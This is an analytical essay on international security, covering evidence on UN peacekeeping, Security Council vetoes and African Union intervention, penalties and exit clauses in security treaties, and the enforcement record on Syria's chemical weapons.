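Peacekeeping differs from enforcement, and the Charter does not mention it. Peacekeepers traditionally deploy with the consent of the parties, stay impartial, and fire only in self-defence. Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN's second Secretary-General, placed peacekeeping in "Chapter VI-and-a-half", between peaceful mediation and coercion. The distinction is now less clear because the Council often gives peacekeepers Chapter VII authority to protect civilians, even where the government has agreed to their presence.

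Bosnia shows how a mandate can uphold a settlement. After the Dayton peace agreement of 1995, the Council authorised a NATO-led force of about 60,000 to make the parties comply with its military terms. The parties had agreed to this in advance and knew the troops were coming. Without such an arrangement, the Council's powers are a poor substitute for a guarantee. As Johnstone points out, the Charter does not oblige the Council to respond to aggression, so a faction or small state that disarms cannot know how the fifteen members will vote if it is attacked.

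### What peacekeepers achieve

Comparing countries that received peacekeepers with those that did not can be very misleading. Suppose that 50 civil wars end in promising conditions and 50 in bad ones. Without peacekeepers, war resumes in 20 per cent of the promising cases and 60 per cent of the bad ones, and peacekeepers halve both rates. If the UN sends them to 10 promising cases and 40 bad ones, war resumes in 13 of the 50 countries with peacekeepers and 14 of the 50 without, so a simple comparison would suggest that peacekeepers have almost no effect.

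In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), Fortna first studied where peacekeepers go, then controlled for conditions that affect both their deployment and the chances of peace. She found that peacekeeping makes peace after civil wars considerably more durable. In a 2008 book, she estimated that it reduces the risk of renewed war by more than half on cautious assumptions, and by 75 to 85 per cent on less cautious ones. She also found that peacekeepers tend to go to the harder cases, so a comparison without such controls probably understates their effect.

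According to Fortna, missions that relied on consent did about as well as missions with enforcement powers. This counts against the view that success depends entirely on the threat of force. Peacekeepers can also reassure each side that the other is complying, and keep a local shooting from restarting the war. This helps when both sides want peace but distrust each other, as in a coordination game, but it would help much less against a leader who has decided to attack.

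In *Beyond keeping peace* (2014), Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon examined whether the size and make-up of a mission affected battle deaths in African civil wars from 1992 to 2011. Armed troops reduced deaths, while police and unarmed observers did not. The model predicts roughly 70 per cent fewer battle deaths with 10,000 troops than with none.

Their earlier article, *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (2013), used monthly data on African conflicts from 1991 to 2008. It predicts that the number of civilians killed in a typical month falls from 106 with no peacekeeping troops to fewer than two with 8,000. A 98 per cent reduction is hard to take literally, and few missions have that many troops, but it is plausible that deploying more troops reduces civilian killings.

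To address selection bias, the three researchers relate each month's deaths to the personnel in place the month before, and repeat their tests on conflicts matched for similar conditions. Some bias may remain because governments contribute soldiers more readily to missions that look survivable. Some of the troops may therefore arrive because a war is already calming down.

In *United Nations peacekeeping dynamics and duration post civil conflict peace*, Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2016) returned to the period after the fighting stops. They again found that more troops made renewed war less likely, while other kinds of personnel had no such effect. This supports Walter's emphasis on physical protection and need not contradict Fortna. A battalion that both sides have invited can still stand between a disarmed rebel camp and the army, even if its mandate rules out an offensive.

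### Which conflicts get enforcement

Whether anyone intervenes to protect civilians depends heavily on who is killing them. Whidden (2025), in *The Politics of Peace Enforcement*, counted 223 cases between 2006 and 2025 in which governments or armed groups killed more than 100 unarmed civilians. The Security Council newly authorised coercive measures in eight of them, or 3.6 per cent, even though Whidden counts sanctions as well as force.

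| Main perpetrators | Cases with new coercive measures |
|---|---|
| Government forces | Sudan (2006), Côte d'Ivoire (2011), Libya (2011) |
| Armed groups | Democratic Republic of the Congo (2013), Mali (2013), Central African Republic (2013), Haiti (2025) |
| Both | South Sudan (2016) |

The 3.6 per cent figure somewhat understates how active the Council is. Whidden counts many long wars once for each year, so the Democratic Republic of the Congo alone accounts for more than a dozen of the cases without intervention, and the definition excludes renewals of existing mandates. Some countries also did not need coercion. In Kenya in 2008, mediators ended the violence after a disputed election by negotiating a power-sharing deal.

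Whidden finds that intervention against some governments is ruled out from the start. A permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto any resolution against itself, and nobody will seriously propose invading a nuclear-armed state. For other governments, three events usually come before intervention. First, killing escalates during an armed conflict, typically past 1,000 civilian deaths. Senior UN officials or investigators then describe it as a possible atrocity crime (genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity or ethnic cleansing). Finally, a regional organisation asks for action or endorses it. Even then, the Council almost never acts if a permanent member is protecting the government.

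Libya met all these conditions in 2011. Muammar Gaddafi had few allies, the League of Arab States asked for a no-fly zone, and Russia and China abstained instead of using their vetoes. Syria's government killed far more people, but Russia protected it. Whidden developed the theory partly from the cases it explains and tested it in detail on only six of them, so its fit with those cases is weaker evidence than it seems. But the central role of the permanent members is hard to dispute. By Whidden's count, 38 of the 43 situations in which China, Russia or the United States cast vetoes between 2011 and 2025 involved atrocity crimes.

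Since Libya, the Council has not authorised force against a government for attacking its own people, except in the mixed case of South Sudan. NATO's campaign in Libya began as an operation to protect civilians and ended with Gaddafi's overthrow, which Russia and China regarded as an abuse of the mandate. Other rulers had reason to conclude that a mandate to protect civilians can be used to overthrow a regime. A ruler who fears for his own regime therefore has good reason to cultivate good relations with a permanent member, which could veto such a mandate.

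Authorisation also does not guarantee that troops will arrive. In August 2006 the Council decided to expand a UN mission into Darfur, in western Sudan, but Sudan refused to admit it and the force never deployed there. A joint mission of the UN and the African Union followed a year later, with Sudan's consent.

### The African Union's consent in advance

African states tried to remove the need for consent during a crisis by giving it beforehand. Article 4(h) of the African Union's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act of 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in "grave circumstances". The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that these are war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Assembly of heads of state and government decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. No member has a veto, so on paper this is a stronger commitment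 than anything in the UN Charter.

The African Union has never used Article 4(h) to send troops into a country against its government's wishes. It came closest in December 2015, when its Peace and Security Council authorised 5,000 troops for Burundi, where the president's decision to seek a third term had led to killings. The Council gave the government four days to accept the troops and threatened to invoke Article 4(h) if it refused. Burundi refused, calling the force an invasion, and in January 2016 the Assembly declined to deploy it and sent a delegation to talk to the president instead.

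One obstacle is Article 53 of the UN Charter, which requires regional organisations to get the Security Council's authorisation for enforcement action and so would bring back the veto. Some lawyers argue that a state which ratified the African Union's Constitutive Act has already consented to intervention, so it is not enforcement under the Charter. Hilal (2025), in *Beyond the UNSC*, takes the stricter view that regional organisations remain subordinate to the Council. The argument remains largely theoretical because the Union has never tested it.

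Money and politics have probably mattered more. The Union depends on outsiders to pay for and transport large missions, though since 2023 the Council has been willing to consider UN funding for operations that the Union leads. The heads of state who would have to vote for an intervention could later be targets of one, so those who expect to face protests or a rebellion have little wish to set a precedent. States thus accepted a binding rule about atrocities when each could imagine it applying to somebody else, but they left enforcement to governments that share an interest in avoiding it.

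### How far the comparison extends to treaties between states

Walter's theory also explains why states need guarantors less often than rebels do. States that make peace keep their armies and borders and can look for allies, so a broken agreement may leave them no worse off. Most arms control treaties also leave their parties heavily armed. The comparison with civil wars is closest when a treaty would take away what a state relies on to survive, and even then a guarantee can work only under certain conditions.

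The guarantor has to be stronger than whoever might cheat. Ethiopia was much stronger than Sudan in 1972, and NATO was much stronger than any army in Bosnia. Outsiders can also reverse a conquest by a fairly powerful state, as the coalition that freed Kuwait did in 1991. No such outsider exists for the United States, China or Russia. Even a coalition strong enough to defeat one of them would probably not accept the damage from nuclear retaliation. The threat of retaliation protects weaker nuclear powers too. North Korea's economy is tiny, but the UN Security Council has never gone beyond sanctions since the country tested a nuclear weapon.

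Violations also have to be visible, as when an army shells a rebel camp or moves tanks into a demilitarised zone. Certainty that nobody has hidden any weapons is less important. Walter found that former enemies rarely expected complete honesty about this, and felt safer if each kept some weapons that the other could see. This finding is much less reassuring for weapons such as nuclear warheads or biological agents, where a small hidden stock could be decisive, than for ordinary forces, where a few hidden rifles cannot decide a war. A guarantor may be unsure whether such a stock exists, and the rivals' fear of inspection makes it harder to find out.

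The guarantor also needs enough time to respond. Chad's new government collapsed within months while the promised force failed to appear, whereas the troops in Zimbabwe were at the assembly points when the rebels arrived. A slow response can still help if the damage is reversible, as it was in Kuwait, which recovered its independence after almost seven months of occupation. But a guarantee that takes months to organise does very little for a country that a nuclear strike could destroy in half an hour.

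Finally, the guarantor has to be willing to act. In Rwanda, the government and the rebels signed a peace agreement in 1993, and the UN sent about 2,500 peacekeepers to help carry it out. When the genocide began in April 1994, extremists murdered ten Belgian soldiers, Belgium pulled out, and the Council cut the force to about 270. The veto had nothing to do with this. Nor does it fully explain Ukraine. Johnstone observes that the United States and its allies could lawfully have fought for Ukraine in 2022 without the Council, under the Charter's right of collective self-defence. They chose not to risk a war with Russia. (This is also the weak point of many alliance promises.)

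A guarantor with strong interests of its own is more likely to act, but may be hard to remove. Syria was willing to police Lebanon in 1976, and its troops stayed until 2005.

These conditions are easiest to meet in settlements between small or middle-sized states that a great power wants to keep at peace. Under the 1979 treaty with Israel, for example, Egypt recovered the Sinai but agreed to limit its forces there, and tanks crossing a desert are hard to hide. When the threat of a Soviet veto ruled out a UN force, the United States organised a separate one, the Multinational Force and Observers, which has monitored the border area since 1982. Washington also promised Israel that it would consider action if Egypt broke the treaty. Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons, so a nuclear-armed state can benefit from a guarantor even though nobody could safely use force against that state.

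Research on wars between states partly supports this optimism. In *Interstate Peacekeeping*, Fortna finds that peacekeepers make peace last longer after these wars too, other things being equal. But Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen found in 2005 that ceasefires between states were more likely to break down if outsiders had pressed the two sides to stop fighting before either had won. Peacekeepers who depend on consent may also have to leave if it is withdrawn. In May 1967 Egypt told an earlier UN force to leave Sinai, and within three weeks it was at war with Israel.

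Even a small state may escape enforcement if a permanent member of the Security Council shields it. The comparison with civil wars hardly applies among the great powers themselves. Each can veto Council action, none has a stronger neighbour to fear, and a promise by one to punish the other two would amount to a threat of nuclear war. A treaty between them therefore has to leave each side strong enough to survive the others' cheating, just as an army that cannot count on peacekeepers will want to keep its weapons.

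## Who punishes a state that breaks a security treaty

*Punishment provisions* (Koremenos, 2016) found that only about one-sixth of security treaties contain a formal penalty for breaking them, compared with almost half of economic agreements. This seems backwards, because a country that builds more missiles than it promised may be able to conquer its treaty partners, while one that sells more than its coffee quota only costs them some money.

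Koremenos (2012, *What's Left Out and Why?*) drew 234 agreements at random, within four subjects, from the treaties that governments have registered with the United Nations. She left out agreements with international organisations and those that only carry out or extend an earlier treaty.

| Subject | Agreements in the sample | With a formal penalty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 47 | 46% |
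| Human rights | 41 | 18 | 44% |
| Security | 47 | 8 | 17% |
| Environment | 43 | 4 | 9% |

With only 47 security agreements, the true share could be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The count is also generous, because it includes treaties that only let a member complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member could veto any penalty against itself. Three of these treaties ban biological weapons, nuclear weapons on the seabed, and the hostile use of environmental modification. Without these three, the share for security would fall to about 11 per cent.

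### Penalties outside the text

Koremenos argues that states sometimes leave a penalty out of a treaty but still expect to punish violators. Members that differ greatly find it hard to agree on a penalty in advance. Omitting the penalty also lets them treat a friend's violation more leniently than an enemy's. Her main example is the NPT, which has no penalty clause even though a member could gain a great deal by secretly building a nuclear weapon.

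The NPT has an indirect route to punishment. Members without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspection, and the agency's statute requires its board to report violators to the Security Council. The board has some discretion over whether to report, and the Council does not have to act. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium. The board expressed serious concern but did not report the country to the Council. It reported Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. South Korea's experiments were tiny and its government had disclosed them, so favouritism does not fully explain the difference. Still, a fixed penalty would have made it harder to treat the two countries differently.

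India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without joining the NPT, and on the whole they suffered less for it than Iran, Iraq and North Korea, which had joined. This may mean that other states punish the broken promise as well as the weapon. But the United States was also much friendlier with the first three, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of membership from the effect of friendship. (Washington did impose sanctions on India and Pakistan after their 1998 tests, and lifted most of them within a few years.)

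Koremenos's statistics are not much help with security treaties. She estimated how likely each agreement was to contain a penalty, given its subject, the number of parties and the problems they faced. A strong temptation to cheat raised the chance by about 30 percentage points. Her candidates for informal punishment are the 14 agreements that had no penalty even though her model put the chance of one at 50 per cent or more. Only one of the 14, a collective security treaty, concerns security, and the NPT is not among them. A missing penalty clause could also mean that the members never intended to punish anyone.

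### Whether treaties need penalties

Most treaties may not need punishments. In 1993, the international law specialists Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally mean to keep their agreements because they negotiated the terms to suit their interests. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, a government's lack of money or expertise, or the time it takes to make changes. Their remedy was to clarify the rules, monitor what states do, and help those that are struggling. They thought that if an agreement is well designed, enforcement issues "are likely to be manageable" (quoted in Koremenos).

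The United States broke the Chemical Weapons Convention by destroying its stockpile late. Its deadline, after one extension, was April 2012, but it did not finish until July 2023. Nobody seriously thought it was keeping the weapons to use them. Burning or neutralising old nerve gas near American towns was slow, expensive and unpopular, and a penalty would not have made it much easier.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that a high rate of compliance is weak evidence about whether penalties are necessary. The need for penalties depends on a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Suppose a state has 1,000 missiles and plans to scrap 50 old ones. A treaty that limits it to 950 gives it no reason to cheat. A limit of 500 might give it a strong reason, and its rival would want to know who will punish a breach. If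 the two sides cannot agree on an answer, they will probably settle for 950, and both will comply fully.

High compliance fits both explanations, so deep treaties without credible penalties provide a better test. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme counts heavily against the Chayeses. The ban was clear enough, and stopping would have been cheaper than continuing. Koremenos's data also fit their theory poorly. If incapacity caused most breaches, one would expect treaties to promise help with compliance, but only six of the 234 do, and three of those contain penalties as well. (Governments may arrange aid separately, so this is weaker evidence than the Soviet case.)

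Downs, Rocke and Barsoom have the better argument about treaties that protect a state's survival, because one deliberate breach of such a treaty matters more than many late reports. The Chayeses may still be right about most breaches.

### When the threat of future punishment works

In a repeated prisoners' dilemma, let each state receive 3 per round if both show restraint, 2 if both arm, and 4 if it arms alone. If the other state is certain to retaliate permanently, cheating is deterred when each state values the next round at least half as much as the present one.

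Now let *q* be the chance that the victim both notices the breach and is still able to respond. If it cannot, the cheater goes on receiving 4 in every round. Restraint is then worthwhile if

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + *d* × [2*q* + 4(1 − *q*)]/(1 − *d*)

which simplifies to *q* × *d* ≥ ½. For a patient state, with *d* at 0.9, *q* has to be at least 56 per cent. If one successful breach ends the contest, *q* is zero and no amount of patience is enough.

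The prize for winning outright may also be larger. If the cheater would receive 10 per round after a decisive breach instead of 4, *q* must be at least 89 per cent when *d* is 0.9, and about 88 per cent when *d* is 0.99. Patience hardly lowers the threshold, because a patient state cares more about both future punishment and the future rewards of conquest. Similarly, in a 1984 passage that Koremenos also quotes, Charles Lipson saw little hope for stable, extensive cooperation on security because one side could put the other at an "immediate and overwhelming disadvantage", a danger that most economic agreements do not involve.

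This may help explain why security treaties contain so few penalties. A state that survives a breach can usually respond without a clause permitting it, and a state that does not survive cannot use one. Rivals can deter cheating more by keeping forces that would survive a surprise attack, or by detecting breaches early, than by adding penalties, since both measures raise *q*.

Expecting an agreement to last can also make it harder to reach. James Fearon pointed out in 1998 that states must choose among many possible agreements before they can enforce one. The longer they expect the agreement to last, the more reason each has to keep its word, but also to hold out for better terms.

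Suppose a treaty could take two forms, one giving a state a benefit of 6 a year and the other 4. If the state holds out for a year, it loses the 4 it would have received under the worse version but has a one-in-four chance of winning the better one. That chance is worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 for every year the treaty will last, so holding out is worthwhile only if the treaty will last more than eight years. The other side can make the same calculation, so both may refuse a deal that each would prefer to no deal.

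Fearon's argument implies that talks can fail even when the parties trust each other to comply, because an agreement they expect to hold is worth bargaining hard over. An imminent catastrophe should make both sides more willing to compromise because delay becomes more harmful, though the side that fears it less can still hold out for better terms.

### How states punish violators

The easiest punishment to arrange is for the injured state to stop complying as well. When states banned the use of poison gas in 1925, Britain, France and the Soviet Union, among others, reserved the right to use it against an enemy that used it first. Britain and Germany both had large stocks of gas in the Second World War but did not use them against each other in battle, probably in part because they feared retaliation and because gas was difficult to use. Italy had used mustard gas in 1935–36 against Ethiopia,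 which could not retaliate in kind.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans members from using chemical weapons under any circumstances, even in retaliation, so they need some other way to punish a violator.

Economic sanctions need more cooperation and often hurt the states that impose them. The League of Nations restricted trade with Italy for invading Ethiopia but did not cut off its oil, partly because Britain and France hoped for Italian help against Germany. Scholars disagree about how often sanctions work. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott counted 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990. Robert Pape re-examined the 40 in 1997 and accepted only five, mostly because he thought force had decided the others. Both counts leave out states that complied for fear of sanctions before any were imposed. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea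 after its nuclear test in 2006, but they failed to stop it from testing five more bombs by 2017.

States are more likely to carry out a punishment that benefits them. Koremenos gives the example of the coffee agreements that began in the 1960s, under which an exporter that oversold could lose part of its later quota. Other members had reason to apply this penalty because it left more of the market for them. In security, states often punish a violator by arming or finding allies against it. Finland and Sweden joined NATO to protect themselves, not to uphold the UN Charter, but their membership still left Russia worse off for invading Ukraine.

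A state can destroy a forbidden weapon by force, but unless it acts in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, it breaks international law too. Force can also backfire. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under IAEA inspection. The Council condemned the attack, and Iraq then built a larger nuclear programme in secret.

### Trade restrictions and the Montreal Protocol

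The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that stayed outside the treaty could keep using CFCs and still benefit from other countries' cuts. The negotiators therefore required members to restrict trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them.

Trade restrictions change a country's incentive to join. Suppose joining costs a country 2 more than it gets back from its own contribution to protecting the ozone layer, and its trade in the affected goods with the whole world is worth 10. Without restrictions, the country keeps the 10 whether or not it joins, so it stays out. With restrictions, members trade these goods only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders.

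| Share of world trade inside the treaty | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 − 2 = 2 | 6 | Stay out |
| 60% | 6 − 2 = 4 | 4 | Either |
| 80% | 8 − 2 = 6 | 2 | Join |

The restrictions turned a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game. To reduce the risk of too few members, the negotiators delayed the treaty's start until at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. The restrictions were credible because they protected manufacturers inside the treaty from competitors outside it.

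Every member of the UN had joined by 2009. Trade restrictions were only part of the reason. Chemical companies had developed substitutes, and from 1990 richer members paid poorer ones' extra costs, which mattered a good deal to China and India. (Koremenos classes the Protocol as a treaty with assistance and no penalty, presumably because the trade restrictions apply to outsiders and not to violators.)

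The members of the Montreal Protocol later used both funding and trade restrictions to respond to a breach. In 1995 Russia announced that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and donors paid to close the factories, which stopped production in 2000. Both sides could cite this case, the Chayeses for the funding and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom for the restrictions, but it doesn't show whether either measure would have been enough alone.

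The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members. American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to ratify it in 1997, partly because they feared losing exports. But trade restrictions do little to sway a government that thinks it needs a weapon to survive. Syria, which saw its chemical weapons as a deterrent to Israel, stayed out until 2013.

### Koplow's plan for a world without nuclear weapons

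Koplow (2016), in *You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat*, considers how states could enforce a treaty that abolished nuclear weapons. Inspectors would have to catch a violator quickly, and the other parties would have to deny it any military benefit, if necessary by bombing its weapons plants. Bombing them would normally need the Security Council's approval. Any of the Council's permanent members, all nuclear powers today, could veto it to protect itself or an ally. Koplow thinks the leading states could not safely disarm on those terms.

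Koplow proposes bypassing the UN Security Council with a treaty that creates a new body, which could authorise force by a large majority, with no veto. There are two legal obstacles. Under Article 103, the UN Charter takes priority over any treaty that conflicts with it. The Charter's ban on the use of force is also widely regarded as a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that a treaty conflicting with it is void. Koplow answers that a state joining the treaty would consent in advance to the others using force against it if it cheated. He calls this a close case but concludes that such a treaty could be valid.

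The practical difficulty seems greater than the legal one. Bernard Baruch also wanted to remove the veto in 1946, and Henry Wallace's objection still applies, because a vote to punish a great power doesn't make it easier to defeat. The new body also wouldn't have to act. African states have already consented to let the African Union intervene against atrocities, but it has never used that power against an unwilling government.

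Koplow's plan does have one advantage over enforcement today. If every state had disarmed, a violator would start with few or no nuclear weapons, so the others could attack it with less fear of retaliation. They would have to attack early, and a body without a veto might save time. The risk of retaliation would be greater if the violator had secretly kept 50 warheads.

### Syria's chemical weapons

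On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The United States blamed Bashar al-Assad's government and prepared to bomb it. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September, under pressure from both powers and to avert air strikes, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026).

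A treaty is void if an unlawful threat of force produced it, so Syria might have had grounds to contest its membership in the Chemical Weapons Convention. But Assad said publicly that he had acted on Russia's proposal, not because of American threats.

In Resolution 2118, the Security Council unanimously endorsed the plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons (Scoop, *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction*, 2026). The resolution threatened measures under Chapter VII if Syria failed to comply, but the Council would have needed another vote to impose them, and Russia could veto it.

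The plan achieved a lot at first. Syria shipped out about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Naharnet's *All Syria Chemical Weapons Effluent Destroyed*. *Statement by the OPCW Director-General on the Destruction of Syrian Chemicals* (Üzümcü, 2014) reports that an American ship, the *Cape Ray*, destroyed 600 tonnes of the most dangerous ones at sea, including 581 tonnes of a sarin ingredient. Ahmet Üzümcü led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the convention, at the time. A contractor in Texas disposed of the last declared material by January 2016, according to the OPCW's *Destruction of declared Syrian chemical weapons completed* (2016).

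But Syria had not declared everything. The German broadcaster DW reported that Syria listed 26 sites and that the OPCW suspects about 100 more. Syrian forces used sarin again in Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine in Douma in 2018. The convention bans the use of chlorine as a weapon, but inspectors cannot remove it because every country needs it to purify water.

Other states tried several punishments.

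| Event | What followed |
|---|---|
| Threat of American air strikes, 2013 | Syria joined the convention and gave up the weapons it declared |
| American air strikes after Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | Syria used chlorine in Douma a year later |
| American, British and French air strikes after Douma, 2018 | Fewer reported attacks, though the government was also winning the war |
| Loss of voting rights in the OPCW, 2021 | No complete declaration |
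| Fall of Assad, December 2024 | Cooperation with inspectors |

In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed UN Security Council sanctions on Syria over chemical attacks, and that November Russia ended a joint UN-OPCW investigation by vetoing its renewal. The OPCW's members, who have no veto, voted in 2018 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. Its investigators found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on Latamenah in 2017. In April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for election and hold office in the OPCW, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) notes that this was the first time the organisation had suspended a member's rights since its founding in 1997.

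Koplow's idea of bypassing the veto therefore worked for identifying who was responsible and for imposing a mild penalty, but a government fighting for its survival was unlikely to care much about losing its vote in The Hague.

The new government let inspectors in, and in May 2026 they found chemical munitions that Assad had hidden, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria's UN ambassador said his government had supported 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. The discovery makes it very hard to blame the incomplete declaration on ambiguity or incapacity. Britain's delegate called it further proof of an attempt to "actively deceive" other countries.

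The 2013 threat probably worked as well as it did because Washington could see whether Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and whether the chemicals left. Assad could meet those visible demands and still keep a hidden reserve. The threat was still worth making, because without it Syria would have had another 1,300 tonnes of chemicals during a war in which jihadist groups captured several of its military bases.

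The OPCW's executive council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026 (Abdulghany, 2026, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). The decision rewarded Syria for cooperating, although it had not finished eliminating its chemical weapons. Syria did not destroy 42 of the bombs found in May until August, and in early November inspectors identified what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

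*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that any declaration will ever be completely accurate. After Assad fell, Israel bombed known chemical weapons stocks to keep them from "radicals". Katoub said the air strikes have made the remnants harder to find.

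## Leaving a treaty when survival is at stake

A state that lawfully leaves a treaty breaks no promise, so the other parties have no breach to punish. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, criticises international relations scholars for treating withdrawal and cheating as the same thing. A state that cheats usually hides the violation and hopes the others will keep complying, while a state that withdraws announces it, usually months ahead, which gives the others time to prepare.

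Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties* that, under the Vienna Convention, a state withdrawing from a treaty must keep its obligations until the notice period ends and remains responsible for earlier violations. For example, a government that withdraws after inspectors discover its secret weapons programme is still answerable for that programme.

### Who decides that survival is in danger

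The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, contained a typical supreme-interests clause. A party that wanted to leave had to give six months' notice and describe the extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject that it thought had jeopardised its supreme interests. Abram Chayes, whom Helfer quotes, pointed out that the withdrawing state alone judges whether the events fit that description.

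The clause therefore restrains a state mainly by making it wait and explain itself.

| Treaty | Notice | Reasons the state must give | Can exit take effect during a war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 3 months | None | Yes |
| NPT, 1968 | 3 months, to the other parties and the UN Security Council | The extraordinary events | Yes |
| ABM Treaty, 1972, and INF Treaty, 1987 | 6 months | The extraordinary events | Yes |
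| New START, 2010 | 3 months | The extraordinary events | Yes |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | 6 months | A full explanation | No |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 12 months | The extraordinary events | No |

A state can leave the landmine ban without claiming that its supreme interests are in danger. The ban's rule on withdrawing during a war resembles one in the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians. Such rules would be of little use if a government could abandon them once a war began.

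If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention presumes that states cannot leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared a draft for the International Law Commission in 1963, wanted a more specific rule, with lists of treaties that states could leave, such as alliances, and treaties they could not, such as disarmament treaties. Under that rule, a threatened state could have lost an ally's protection while still bound by its promise to disarm. The lists divided the Commission, which settled for vaguer wording.

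North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, but the covenant has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General said withdrawal required the consent of every other party, and Denmark refused. North Korea seems to have accepted that it was still bound, since it sent the covenant's committee an overdue report in 2000. The lack of an exit kept the country in the covenant but did not give North Koreans the rights it promises.

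### Changed circumstances and necessity

A state can also argue that circumstances have changed so much that its consent no longer holds. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows this only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that no international tribunal has accepted such a claim since the Vienna Convention came into force.

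The plea of necessity leaves the treaty in place but excuses a state for not keeping it. Under articles that the International Law Commission adopted in 2001, the breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which the duty is owed. A state cannot use the plea if it helped to cause the danger or if the treaty rules the plea out.

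In 1989 Hungary stopped work on a dam project that it had agreed by treaty to build with Czechoslovakia. It pleaded necessity, saying the dams threatened its water supply and natural environment, and also argued that the end of communism had changed the basis of the treaty. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected both claims. It accepted that the environment could be an essential interest, but found the danger too uncertain and distant, and thought Hungary had other ways of dealing with it. The Court added that even a valid plea of necessity would not have ended the treaty, because the duty to comply revives when the danger passes.

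A state facing invasion has a much stronger claim to be in grave and imminent danger than Hungary did. But it would still have to show that breaking the treaty was the only way to save itself, which is hard when the weapon the treaty bans is one of many that might help.

### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

In July 1996, the International Court of Justice came closest to deciding what a state may lawfully do to survive. The UN General Assembly had asked it whether international law ever allows the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court advised that using them would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not "conclude definitively" whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

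The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, used his casting vote to adopt it. Of the seven who voted against it, three thought using nuclear weapons was unlawful in every circumstance, while others objected that the Court had failed to answer the question or should not have taken it up.

The Court did not say who decides when survival is at stake. It also left unclear whether a state could use nuclear weapons to save an ally. One passage refers to the survival of the state using them, but the final answer refers to the survival of "a State". The difference matters to countries such as Estonia, which rely on American nuclear weapons.

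The opinion does not release states from treaties. An NPT member that has promised not to build nuclear weapons must withdraw before it can lawfully have them, even if it faces destruction. The judges also agreed unanimously that states have a duty to pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament.

### How an exit changes the value of a promise

Helfer argues that an exit right makes governments more willing to join a treaty, and perhaps to accept deeper commitments, because they can leave if it turns out badly. The right also makes each government less willing to rely on the others.

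Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapons ban is worth 10 to state A in normal times. There is a 10 per cent chance that a new enemy will appear, in which case being bound would leave A worse off by 200. If A cannot leave the ban, it expects to lose 11 (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200), so it refuses to join. If it can leave when the enemy appears, it expects to gain 9.

Suppose State B gains 20 from a weapons ban with State A if the ban lasts, but loses 30 if A leaves after B has scrapped its weapons. B should join only if it thinks the chance of A leaving is below 40 per cent (20/50). A notice period gives B time to rearm. If this reduces B's loss to 10, B can accept a chance of up to 67 per cent (20/30). How much the notice period helps depends on the weapon, since a country can make landmines in six months but cannot build a submarine.

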